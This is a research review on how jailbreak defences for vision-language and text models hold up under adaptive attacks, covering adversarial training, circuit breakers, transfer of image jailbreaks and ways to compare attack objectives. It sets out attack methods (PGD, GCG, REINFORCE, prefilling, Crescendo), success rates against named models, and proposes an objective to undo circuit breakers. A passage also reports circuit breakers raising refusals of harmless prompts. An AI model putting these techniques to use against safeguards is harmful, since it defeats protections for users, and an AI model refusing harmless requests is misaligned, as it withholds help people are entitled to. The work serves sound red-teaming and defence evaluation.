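*Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called ProEAT, later renamed E²AT. It trains the connector and the language model to refuse harmful requests that come with adversarial images and text. PGD generates the training images with a budget of 8/255, and GCG generates the text in 20 iterations, a short search compared with the 500 steps Geisler and colleagues used in their GCG experiments.

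The main results come from two public benchmarks of fixed prompts and images. On one, the weighted average ASR for LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 45.2% to 5.4%. Nobody had optimised these inputs against the trained model, so the result is evidence of robustness to known jailbreaks but not to a new PGD attack.

The paper also reports an adaptive test, with an attacker who is "fully aware" of the defence and makes 100 attempts with each of three attacks.

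| Attack | Original LLaVA (%) | Trained LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAP (image and text) | 68 | 2 |
| GCG (text) | 98 | 8 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 100 | 8 |

These are large reductions, but the discussion of the test doesn't explain how the researchers adapted the attacks. They may have rerun each search on the trained weights, or they may have also changed the objective. Changing the objective matters because the model was trained against attacks that aim at affirmative replies. An attacker who knew this could choose openings that suit the trained model, or score whole responses. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that the attacker can reach the model only through a public interface, which would rule out the gradients that GCG needs.

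The figures also vary more than expected. Three of the paper's tables list a trained LLaVA with 57.7% accuracy, but they give its ASR under one kind of image attack as 0%, 16% and 27%. If these are the same model, single results such as 2% and 8% have a large margin of error.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes another defence based on adversarial training. It argues that extra steps at run time and ordinary safety training are less effective against white-box perturbations. The claim comes from the developers of a competing defence, but one 2026 retest is consistent with it.

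That retest concerns defences that change only the prompt. In 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a VLM withstood adversarial images better if the prompt warned it about them or began with random text. Malik and colleagues note that this evidence came from a single APGD attack, and they tried the same prompts against their stronger ensemble at 8/255. The prompts then brought only marginal gains on captions for LLaVA with the ordinary encoder, though they still helped models with robust encoders.

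### Attackers who do not know the defence

Defenders can reply that many real attackers know less than an adaptive test assumes. Someone who makes an adversarial image on an open model, or copies one from the internet, cannot optimise it through a private noise filter. A filter that stops most of these images with few drawbacks is useful even if an expert with full access could defeat it.

This is a reasonable argument for using such a defence, but it depends on the method staying secret. Su et al., Lu et al. and Malik et al. all promise to publish their code, so an attacker could study any of these defences on a private copy. The attacker also doesn't need to know which one a product uses, because the EOT objective can average over several plausible defences as easily as over several draws of noise.

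A defence can use randomness without keeping its method secret. An adaptive attacker knows that the system adds noise and how much, but not which noise it will add next. Publishing the code therefore doesn't weaken a defence that relies only on fresh random numbers, and an adaptive test shows whether a defence also relies on secrecy.

Papers should state when their claims assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Su and colleagues conclude that their results confirm a "universal defense for multimodal safety". Their test supports a narrower claim: "On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the defence reduced the ASR of one image, optimised without knowledge of the defence, from 41.4% to 23.5%. We did not test attacks optimised with the defence in place." A buyer could then see that 23.5% is not an upper limit on what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

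## Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its internal representations when it begins to produce harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the defence and tested it on two language models and one VLM. As with adversarial training, running PGD on the protected model already takes the defence into account, but a low ASR could still come from a weak optimiser or a poor objective.

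### How the training works

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach the model's harmful internal states. They therefore change how the model represents harmful text, regardless of the prompt that led to it.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let $r_0(u)$ be the vector that a chosen middle layer of this copy computes for a text $u$, and $r(u)$ the vector from the same layer of the model in training. For a harmful text $u$ and a harmless text $v$, the two losses are

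$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(u)\cdot r_0(u)}{\|r(u)\|\,\|r_0(u)\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|r(v) - r_0(v)\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the new and the original vector. If the original is (1, 0), a new vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives a rerouting loss of 0.6, and (0, 1) gives zero. Turning the vector further, to (−1, 0), gains nothing, because the loss can't go below zero. The retain loss keeps the representations of harmless text where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

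$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training therefore starts with the rerouting loss alone and ends with equal weights on both losses. On the text models, training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

A language model without safety training wrote the harmful examples. For the VLM, LLaVA-NeXT, it also used descriptions of COCO photographs to write harmful requests and answers about them. Zou and colleagues left the image encoder and the connector unchanged and trained only part of the language model. An adversarial image can therefore alter the visual tokens as much as before, and the protection depends on what the language model does with them. The researchers say the defence would not stop an attack that only changes a picture's label, since no label is inherently harmful.

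The rerouting loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful text. The output is often nonsense, which matters when a judge scores it.

### The original tests

The table gives some of the results on text, measured on HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the ASR without and with circuit breakers.

| Attack | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 / 4.9 | 12.4 / 1.2 |
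| GCG | 88.7 / 11.2 | 44.5 / 2.5 |
| Prefilled affirmative opening | 95.0 / 4.9 | 84.9 / 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 / 15.7 | 80.4 / 9.6 |

Prefilling brings the target-prefix loss to zero, yet only 3.3% of the prefilled responses became harmful on the protected Llama 3. An attack that achieved the target-prefix objective perfectly would thus gain very little, unless its input also changed what the model wrote after the opening. The low GCG figure is what one would expect from this objective, whether or not the model can resist others. (The prefilled openings were generic, and Zou and colleagues note that more specific ones can work better.)

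The embedding attack uses the same loss as GCG but optimises the input vectors directly, without requiring them to match real words. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat model for language models. It is more realistic for a VLM, whose visual tokens don't have to match words either.

For the image test, the researchers paired 133 harmful requests with pictures and ran white-box PGD for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 32/255. The attack optimised each picture to make the model produce a target string containing an affirmative response. People then labelled the answers.

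| LLaVA-NeXT | No attack (%) | PGD on the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| With a safety prompt | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3 | 14.3 |

The safety prompt, which told the model to refuse harmful questions, allows a better test of the attack's strength than the unprotected model, which complied with most of the requests anyway. With the safety prompt, the attack raised the number of successes from 16 to 128 out of 133, so it can clearly overcome a refusal. Against circuit breakers, it raised the number from 3 to 19. None of these successes involved hate speech or malware, but the attack succeeded on 22.9% of the requests about illegal activity.

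Zou and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers let the whole system "reliably counter" adversarial images meant to produce harmful output. A tight budget can't explain the low ASR, since the attack's 32/255 is four times the larger of the two common budgets. But the evidence comes from one attack with one kind of objective, and the prefilling results on text suggest this objective favours the defence.

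### The same target with a better search

In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the embedding attack on both protected text models. They found that the original version was very sensitive to its learning rate. It used ordinary gradient descent, which moves each value in proportion to its slope, so the search may barely move if the rate is too low and overshoot if it is too high. They switched to signed gradient descent, as in PGD, and changed the starting point. They then let the attack generate up to 20 responses per request. They did not tune any of the settings.

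| Model with circuit breakers | Original attack (%) | New optimiser and starting point (%) | Also up to 20 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.7 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | 51.7 | 100 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison with the original test, because extra responses raise the ASR even if the attack is no better. On Llama 3, the new optimiser and starting point alone multiplied the ASR by more than five.

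None of these changes altered the target objective, so the retest shows that the original embedding attack was weak, but not whether the objective was weak too. If anything, it shows that maximising the likelihood of a fixed text can be enough to break circuit breakers when the search has enough freedom. Prefilling the opening had almost never led to harmful output, so the optimised vectors must also have affected what the model wrote afterwards.

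The result shows that the researchers' strongest text attack fell far short of the worst case, which is a reason to doubt that their image attack on LLaVA-NeXT came close to it. However, the result doesn't carry over directly to images. PGD normally uses the sign of the gradient already, so the image test may not have had the same fault. An image attacker also has less freedom, because the encoder and connector can produce only some vectors from pictures within the budget.

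### A different target text

A few days after the code for circuit breakers came out, the research group Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which points out that the original evaluation relied on attacks that make a particular text likely. This is true of GCG, the embedding attack and PGD on images. Confirm Labs says it is true of every attack in the evaluation, which is too broad, since the evaluation also included hand-written jailbreaks, translated requests and prompts rewritten by a language model.

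Confirm Labs changed the attack's target from the usual affirmative phrase to another opening and got a harmful answer from the Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers. They called this a moderate vulnerability.

One reader objected that the Confirm Labs researchers had tuned the target on a single request and then tested it on the same request. The reader added that a person or a second model has to write a plausible opening for each request, and that a developer could easily train against such openings. The researchers replied that the successful target was only the fourth they had tried. They doubted that training would help much, because there are so many possible openings. They also argued that robustness claims concern the worst case, so a single failure counts.

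The reader was more interested in how much work a defence makes for the attacker. If circuit breakers force the attacker to run GCG four times per success, choosing a target by hand each time, the reader would consider that a very good result for the defence.

These positions are compatible. One success would refute a claim that this kind of attack never works on the model, but Zou and colleagues had reported a small, nonzero success rate for GCG. One success also doesn't establish a new ASR. If every target worked as rarely as the standard one did in the original test, at least one of four attempts would still succeed about one time in ten.

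A later experiment on many requests supports Confirm Labs' finding. Geisler and colleagues ran GCG on the protected Llama 3 with openings selected by the method of Zhu and colleagues. The ASR was 14%, compared with 2% for the standard openings. The choice of target text made a large difference, as it did on Chameleon, where a full opening did far better than one word. Still, 14% is much lower than the 70% that the same kind of openings achieved on Llama 3 without circuit breakers.

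The post also suggests that some of the protection may come from refusing more requests in general, since a more cautious model will also withstand more attacks. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary conversations. The two results are compatible because ordinary conversations contain few prompts that resemble harmful ones. In one example, the protected model refused to help somebody with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law".

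The extra caution doesn't explain all of the model's robustness, though. Another reader found that it correctly rejected harmful requests written in French and harmful requests with no obviously suspicious words. The Confirm Labs researchers themselves described circuit breakers as a major step forward.

### Changing the objective on text

Geisler and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the objective. They attacked the protected Llama 3 with GCG using both the target-prefix objective and REINFORCE, which scores whole responses, and kept GCG's other settings the same.

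| Objective | Llama 3 8B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target prefix, standard openings | 35 | 2 |
| Target prefix, selected openings | 70 | 14 |
| REINFORCE, starting from the standard openings | 73 | 23 |

The 2% nearly matches the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues measured with GCG. REINFORCE roughly doubled the ASR on the unprotected model but raised it more than tenfold on the protected one. Selected openings did almost as well as REINFORCE on the unprotected model but clearly worse on the protected one. This fits the prefilling results. If the model usually breaks off after an affirmative opening, an attack that can switch to other kinds of response has a larger advantage.

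The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different sets of requests. For the 50%, the researchers started REINFORCE from harmful responses already obtained from the unprotected model, and counted only the requests that had one. If those were all of the 73% in the table, the attack broke at least 36% of the full set, which is still far above 2%. Part of the gain, though, comes from better starting responses.

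The REINFORCE figures could be too high because the same judge guided the search and scored the final responses, and because the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers. A judge may rate such a response as harmful based on its first few lines, even though the answer is of little use to an attacker. The extra computation that REINFORCE needs is unlikely to explain most of the increase, since more steps of ordinary GCG would help little if the model rarely continues harmfully after the target opening.

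Confirm Labs tried an objective based on internal activations, which circuit breakers alter. Its method first makes a more toxic copy of a model, then searches for a way to make the original model's activations resemble the copy's through the prompt alone. Confirm Labs reports that this easily broke the protected model, even when the prompt also had to be fluent, but the summary of its post gives no success rate.

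*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports 100% ASR against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using an attack based on reinforcement learning. It groups circuit breakers with several other defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks but failed against adaptive ones. The result is hard to reconcile with any strong claim of robustness on text. However, the attack differs from the original ones in almost every respect, including both the search method and the objective, so we can't tell which change mattered.

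*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and works towards the harmful one over several turns. The researchers automated 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. An automatic scorer counted 54.2% of the attempts on the protected Llama 3 as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original model. The scorer's results didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method works. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the Crescendo results show a limit of the protection more than an error in the original evaluation.

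### Images against circuit breakers on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues ran the second test on images. They added circuit breakers, trained only on text, to Chameleon and optimised new images and GCG strings against the protected model. As in their main experiments, they targeted the full affirmative opening.

They made one image for each of the 80 test requests. They also made universal images, which they optimised on separate requests and used with all 80. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that were neither harmful nor refusals.

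| Attack | ASR, unprotected (%) | ASR, protected (%) | Refusals, protected (%) | Neither, protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 | 81.3 | 17.4 |
| One image per request, one-hot variant | 71.3 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| One image per request, embedding variant | 70.0 | 3.8 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Universal image from 20 requests, embedding variant | 72.5 | 10.0 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
| GCG, one string per request | 63.8 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |

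The ASR on the protected model ranged from 0% to 10% across all the universal images. Rando and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers trained on text can also protect against adversarial images. Because the training included no altered images, this result is consistent with the idea that the defence acts on harmful output regardless of which input carries the attack.

The last column makes the results harder to interpret because each attack reduced refusals, but most of the responses that replaced them were not harmful. Many may have been gibberish. The protected model often produced strings of special characters, which the judge sometimes misclassified as jailbreaks. The researchers therefore didn't count any response with more than 15 special characters as a success.

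This pattern could come from a circuit breaker that interrupts a harmful answer, or from an objective that makes the model begin an answer but doesn't influence the rest. The ASR doesn't show which, and the researchers don't report how likely the target openings became.

The search also appears to have been incomplete. In the embedding variant, images made for individual requests succeeded three times out of 80, while one universal image succeeded eight times. The attacker could have used the universal image for every request, so a thorough search for individual images should succeed at least as often. The difference could be due to chance, but the per-request result of 3.8% is not an upper limit.

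Images did better than GCG on the unprotected model, but GCG did better than images made for individual requests on the protected one. GCG can search only among real tokens and had fewer of them to change, so it would not be expected to succeed more often if both searches were close to their best. But the defence might also affect the two kinds of input differently.

These figures come from Chameleon with the differentiable approximation replacing its real image tokeniser. The model was also already unusually cautious and often refused harmless requests. An ASR of 10% on this model is therefore weak evidence about other VLMs with circuit breakers.

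### What a stronger image attack would have to show

Both image tests of circuit breakers used affirmative target texts, and no later image attack on the protected LLaVA-NeXT seems to have appeared. The evidence against the defence comes from text models. Rando and colleagues suggest that future work try more flexible objectives, including ones that combine the model's output with its activations.

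An attacker who knows the training loss could try such a combination. If $y^\star$ is the target text and $r(x, y^\star)$ the vector that the protected model computes for it when given the image $x$, one possible objective is

$$L(x) = L_{\text{prefix}}(x) - \lambda\, \frac{r(x, y^\star)\cdot r_0(x, y^\star)}{\|r(x, y^\star)\|\,\|r_0(x, y^\star)\|}$$

where $r_0$ comes from the original model and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term rewards images that undo the rerouting. The attacker needs the original model's weights, which for LLaVA-NeXT are public. Nobody has shown that this would work on images, and it might restore the representation of the opening without restoring that of the answer. REINFORCE would avoid this limitation by scoring the answer itself, but at the start of the search it would have few harmful responses to learn from.

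To show that the objective was the problem, a retest would have to change only the loss, keep the same 133 requests, 32/255 budget and PGD, and give both objectives the same total computing time. The original attack succeeded on 19 requests, so if the two runs were independent, the new one would need about 32 successes before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. People would have to read the responses again, because an automatic judge could mistake the protected model's gibberish for harmful text.

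The loss on the 114 failed requests would help show whether the original search had made the target opening likely or had been too weak, like the first embedding attack. If the new objective reached a low loss but the ASR stayed near 14%, the result would support Zou and colleagues' claim about images much better than their first test could.

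## What failed transfer between models shows

Most commercial VLMs run on private weights, so an attacker can't compute gradients through them. The attacker can instead optimise an image against an open model, called the surrogate, and send that image to the closed one. If the image works there too, the attack has transferred. Without transfer, a white-box attack on an open model threatens few of the products people use.

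A failed transfer is even weaker evidence of a closed model's robustness than a failed direct attack, because the search for an adversarial image never used that model. The image may fail because the closed model is robust, because the surrogate is too different from it, or because the objective favoured an image that works only on the surrogate.

### A search across 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer among more than 40 open VLMs. They built 18 of the models by combining six language models with three vision encoders. They had reason to expect transfer, since GCG's text strings had worked on closed chatbots such as GPT-4, and adversarial images often work on several image classifiers.

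Their objective was the likelihood of fixed harmful responses. For requests $P_n$ with target responses $y_n$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of attacked models, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{M \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{n} \log p_M(y_n \mid x, P_n)$$

A single image had to work for every request. The researchers tried three sets of targets: the usual affirmative openings from AdvBench, hand-edited replies from a dataset in which people had provoked language models into harmful answers, and 48,000 full answers that a language model wrote for the study. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and each search ran for 50,000 steps.

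Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 scale. The average of these ratings is not an attack success rate, since 0.5 could mean that half the responses were fully harmful or that all were rated midway between safe and fully harmful. The researchers also tried Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier as judges but dropped both because their verdicts often differed from the researchers' own.

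Thirty models were attacked one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it targeted in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The attack images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Changing the target texts or the starting image made no difference.

Attacking several models at once did not make the images transfer either. For each of three groups of eight VLMs, the researchers found an image that broke all eight but no model outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

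Each of the 30 models was also tested on the images made to attack the others. Every model resisted those images, even though the image made to attack it directly succeeded. Resistance to transferred images therefore did not indicate robustness to a direct attack.

### Transfer between close relatives

The researchers then studied models that differed in only one detail of their training. All started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights.

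| Attacked model | Target model | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one dataset | Trained on the same data and more | Score rose from about 0.15 to between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Trained for one pass through the data | Same model after three passes | Score of about 0.4, against 0.3 without an attack |
| Trained in one stage | Trained in two stages | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives together | A ninth relative | Score near the maximum, except on the two-stage model, where there was no transfer |

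For comparison, the attacked model in each of the first two rows scored about 0.875. Attacks transferred less well to later versions of the same model as training continued.

On the models with extra training data, the cross-entropy of the target responses fell only slightly, but the harm score at least doubled. An evaluator who measured transfer by cross-entropy would have missed most of it, presumably because the models wrote harmful answers other than the targets.

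These results matter to a company that takes an open VLM, trains it a little further and keeps the new weights private. The public model is still similar to the product, so an attack image made using the public model may also work on the product.

### Two explanations from the researchers

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector plays a critical part in transfer. In two-stage training, the developer trains the connector alone and then trains it together with the language model. One-stage training skips the first step. That first stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point, and this was enough to stop transfer.

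A toy example shows how that could happen. Suppose one connector computes $z_1 + 5z_2$ from two image features and another computes $z_1 - 5z_2$. If $z_2$ is close to zero in ordinary pictures, the two models will behave alike on them. An adversarial image with features (2, 1) produces 7 in one model and −3 in the other. (Longer training also weakened transfer, so the extra stage may matter partly because it is extra training.)

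They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. GCG chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows about $10^{104}$ strings. There are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible 512-by-512 colour images. If a huge number of images break any given set of models, the search may settle on one that exploits peculiarities of those models. This would explain why eight models were no harder to break than one. The researchers expect reliable transfer to need restrictions on the image or a different way of optimising it.

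But the number of possible images can't be the whole explanation. With a budget of 8/255, someone attacking a classifier can still choose from up to about $10^{185{,}000}$ versions of a 224-by-224 image, and such attacks often transfer. Eight models were also enough for strong transfer when they were closely related to the target.

### Two reports of transfer

Cui and colleagues report transfer with a different objective and attribute earlier failures to the uneven loss surface of cross-entropy. *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* also reports transfer after changing the objective, but attributes the earlier failures to requiring a fixed response.

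Neither claim contradicts what Schaeffer and colleagues observed, since they tested only likelihood objectives. Cui and colleagues also found the same failure to transfer when they tested older attacks. They used Qwen2-VL 7B as the surrogate and five other open VLMs as targets. Without an attack, the targets answered 6.0% of AdvBench requests on average. The combined image and text attack of Wang and colleagues succeeded on 70.0% of requests on the surrogate but only 5.2% on the targets. The corpus image of Qi and colleagues scored 5.6% on the targets, but this isn't evidence about transfer, because the image scored only 0.4% on the surrogate.

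The positive results are harder to compare because the two studies differ in much more than the objective.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked models | 30 separately, and groups of up to eight | Qwen2-VL 7B in the main tests |
| Restrictions on the image | None | Several, during the search |
| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | HarmBench classifier |
| Baseline | Same request with the unoptimised image | Ordinary request without an attack |

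The choice of target models does not fully explain the different results, because Qwen-VL-Chat was a target in both studies. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer to it, while Cui and colleagues raised its ASR on AdvBench from 1.9% to 71.9%. The surrogate may matter. Cui and colleagues used a later model from the same family as Qwen-VL-Chat, although they say the two came from distinct training pipelines.

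The HarmBench classifier is one of the judges that Schaeffer and colleagues had dropped. But Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench responses with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen-VL-Chat's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.02 to 0.27, so a lenient classifier can't explain all of the transfer.

The baseline success rate, without the attack, matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues had already criticised a claim of transfer by Niu and colleagues, who did not report this baseline and counted any response as a success unless it began with a listed refusal phrase. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the prompt from one reported success to the same target model without an image, they got almost the same answer.

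Cui and colleagues give a baseline, but their attack also changes the wording of the request. Isolating the effect of the image requires comparing the full attack with the changed wording alone. They ran this comparison too, and they also tested the attack without the new loss and without the restrictions on the image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench.

| | Qwen2-VL (surrogate) (%) | Qwen-VL-Chat (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | LLaVA-1.6 (%) | GLM-4.1V (%) |
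|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Changed wording only | 10.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 2.1 |
| Image with cross-entropy, restricted | 57.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 88.9 | 17.3 |
| Image with new loss, unrestricted | 63.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| Image with new loss, restricted | 72.7 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 92.9 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the full attack appears to add more than 70 points to the ASR. The changed wording alone accounts for all but 1.7 of those points, so the result provides hardly any evidence that the image transferred. On the other three targets, the image adds between 28 and 62 points beyond the effect of the wording.

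### Separating the objective from the rest

With the restrictions kept in place, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss raised the ASR on the four targets by 4 to 33 points. With the new loss kept in place, adding the restrictions raised it by 13 to 44 points, and by more on every target than the change of loss did. On Qwen2.5-VL, either change alone had little effect. An uneven loss surface may therefore partly explain why earlier images did not transfer, but the freedom that the restrictions limit, which Schaeffer and colleagues suspected was a cause, seems to matter at least as much.

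Part of the gain from the new loss may also come from a generally stronger attack, since the loss raised the ASR on the surrogate from 57.7% to 72.7%. But this added strength could hardly explain the rise from 2.9% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The table lacks a version with cross-entropy and no restrictions, which would be closest to the attack of Schaeffer and colleagues, so readers can't tell what the new loss achieves alone. Cui and colleagues also made only one image for each version. Testing each image on hundreds of requests reduces the uncertainty about how well that image works, but another run of the same search might have produced an image that transfers much better or worse.

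To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would make several images for each combination of the two losses and the two image conditions. They would keep the surrogate, training requests, wording and computing time the same. They would then test every image on targets from both studies, using the same judge, and subtract the success rate of an ordinary picture with the same wording. They would also need to compare images that succeed equally often on the surrogate, or they could mistake a stronger attack for one that transfers better.

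If the new loss produced more transfer in both image conditions, the objective would be a cause in its own right. If it helped only when the images were restricted, changing the objective alone would not overturn the 2024 result. If restricted images transferred equally well with either loss, the objective would not be the cause.

### Claims about closed models

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that VLMs may be more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks than language models or image classifiers, but they write that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". In their experiments, images optimised without restrictions to make fixed responses more likely rarely transferred between the models they tried. To show that attacks do not transfer at all, they would have to rule out every other objective, surrogate and kind of image.

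Some attacks on VLMs don't use gradients. Cui and colleagues also tested FigStep, a set of hand-designed pictures, a different one for each request. On SafeBench, another collection of harmful requests, FigStep succeeded on an average of 66.5% of requests across the five target models, compared with 40.6% without an attack.

The results on commercial models are mixed. The image from Qwen2-VL, together with changed wording, raised the ASR from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Some of these gains may come from the wording. The attack achieved almost nothing on two larger models from 2025, where the ASR rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

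Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the surrogate and the targets. In their tests within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with larger surrogates and declined with larger targets. They lacked the computing power to try a surrogate closer in size to GPT-5, so their result can't show whether GPT-5 resists this objective in general or only images made on a much smaller model.

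## How to compare objectives and report robustness

A new attack may succeed more often than an old one because its objective is better, or because it runs for longer, samples more responses, starts from a better image or is scored by a more lenient judge. To measure the objective's contribution, a researcher has to change only the objective.

### A controlled comparison

Attacks using the two objectives should target the same model with the same requests and pictures. They should also use the same perturbation budget, starting points, amount of computation, number of sampled responses and judge.

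A fair comparison of objectives needs the same set-up as well as the same model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR was 85% with the default prompt format of a popular software library, and 71% with Meta's recommended format and weights stored in 8 bits. Leaving out the system message, which gives the model standing instructions, reduced it to 47%. If two papers test two objectives in different set-ups, a ten-point gap in ASR could come entirely from differences in software.

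Each objective also needs the same amount of tuning, because a step size that suits one may be poor for another. A researcher could try the same number of settings for each, using requests that are not in the final test. Geisler and colleagues kept the original attacks' settings when they switched to REINFORCE. Those settings came from earlier work with the target-prefix objective, so the comparison, if anything, favoured that objective.

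One GCG step with REINFORCE takes about nine times as long as an ordinary GCG step, so two attacks with the same number of steps can use very different amounts of computation. Plotting attack success rate against computation shows which objective has the higher success rate at each amount of computation, and whether the ranking changes.

The leading objective does sometimes change. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared two objectives for GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. One targeted the usual affirmative opening. The other had no target text and raised the entropy of the response's first token, so that the model would vary how it began its responses.

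| Model | Steps | One response: affirmative / entropy (%) | 50 responses: affirmative / entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 11 / 11 | 44 / 56 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 250 | 20 / 6 | 87 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22 / 23 | 46 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 37 / 29 | 79 / 84 |

On Gemma with 50 responses, the entropy objective leads after five steps but trails after 250. On Llama after 250 steps, the affirmative objective leads with one response but trails with 50. These reversals are uncertain because gaps of five or eight requests out of 100 could be chance. The 18-point gap on Llama after five steps is less likely to be chance, and an evaluator who sampled only one response would have missed it.

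Small test sets make such comparisons difficult. Beyer and colleagues point out in their position paper that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Using the same requests for both objectives helps. Suppose attacks succeed on 50 of 100 requests with one objective and 42 of 100 with the other. If the objectives were equally good and each was tested on a separate sample, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. But if both were tested on the same 100 requests, and 40 attacks succeeded with both objectives, ten with only the first and two with only the second, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

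### One response or many

If each response to an adversarial image independently has a 0.1 probability of meeting the attack objective, the probability that at least one of 20 responses meets it is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. For the same model and images, an evaluator who scores one response per image could therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, while an evaluator who counts any success among 20 responses could report 88%.

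The ASR with one response per request doesn't determine the ASR with 20, because requests differ in how likely the attack is to succeed on each response. Suppose that probability is 0.2 for half the requests and zero for the rest. The ASR with one response is still 10%, but with 20 responses it is 49%. If one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the ASR stays at 10% however many responses the evaluator samples. A one-response ASR of 10% could therefore correspond to anything from 10% to 88% at 20 responses.

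The number of responses can also change which model looks safer. In the table above, Gemma is more robust than Llama under the affirmative objective with one response (20% against 37%) but less robust with 50 (87% against 79%). The result with one response shows roughly what a single attempt achieves, while the result with 50 is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would achieve.

Sampling extra responses takes little computation compared with optimisation. In the sampling study, Beyer and colleagues calculate that one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens, and one step with REINFORCE as much as 392. Shifting computation from optimisation to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 points with the same total computation. They tested only text models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

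The saving would probably be smaller for image attacks, because PGD does not score hundreds of candidates at each step. By the same count, a PGD step on LLaVA-1.5, which turns an image into 576 visual tokens, takes roughly as much compute as seven or eight such responses.

Sampling more responses also makes it more likely that the judge will wrongly flag at least one. If a judge falsely flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 64% of the time. Researchers who test attacks with many attempts should therefore report the judge's false positive rate and have someone read the responses it flagged.

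### Counting the worst case

Comparing objectives requires a separate attack success rate (ASR) for each, but an estimate of robustness must combine their results, because an attacker can try several objectives and needs to succeed with only one.

| Objective | Cases broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| C | 1, 8 | 20% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 80% |

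If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when objective $j$ breaks case $i$ and 0 otherwise, the combined figure, or union, is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{union}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j s_{ij}$$

AutoAttack scores image classifiers this way. Objective C has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but it is the only one that succeeds on case 8.

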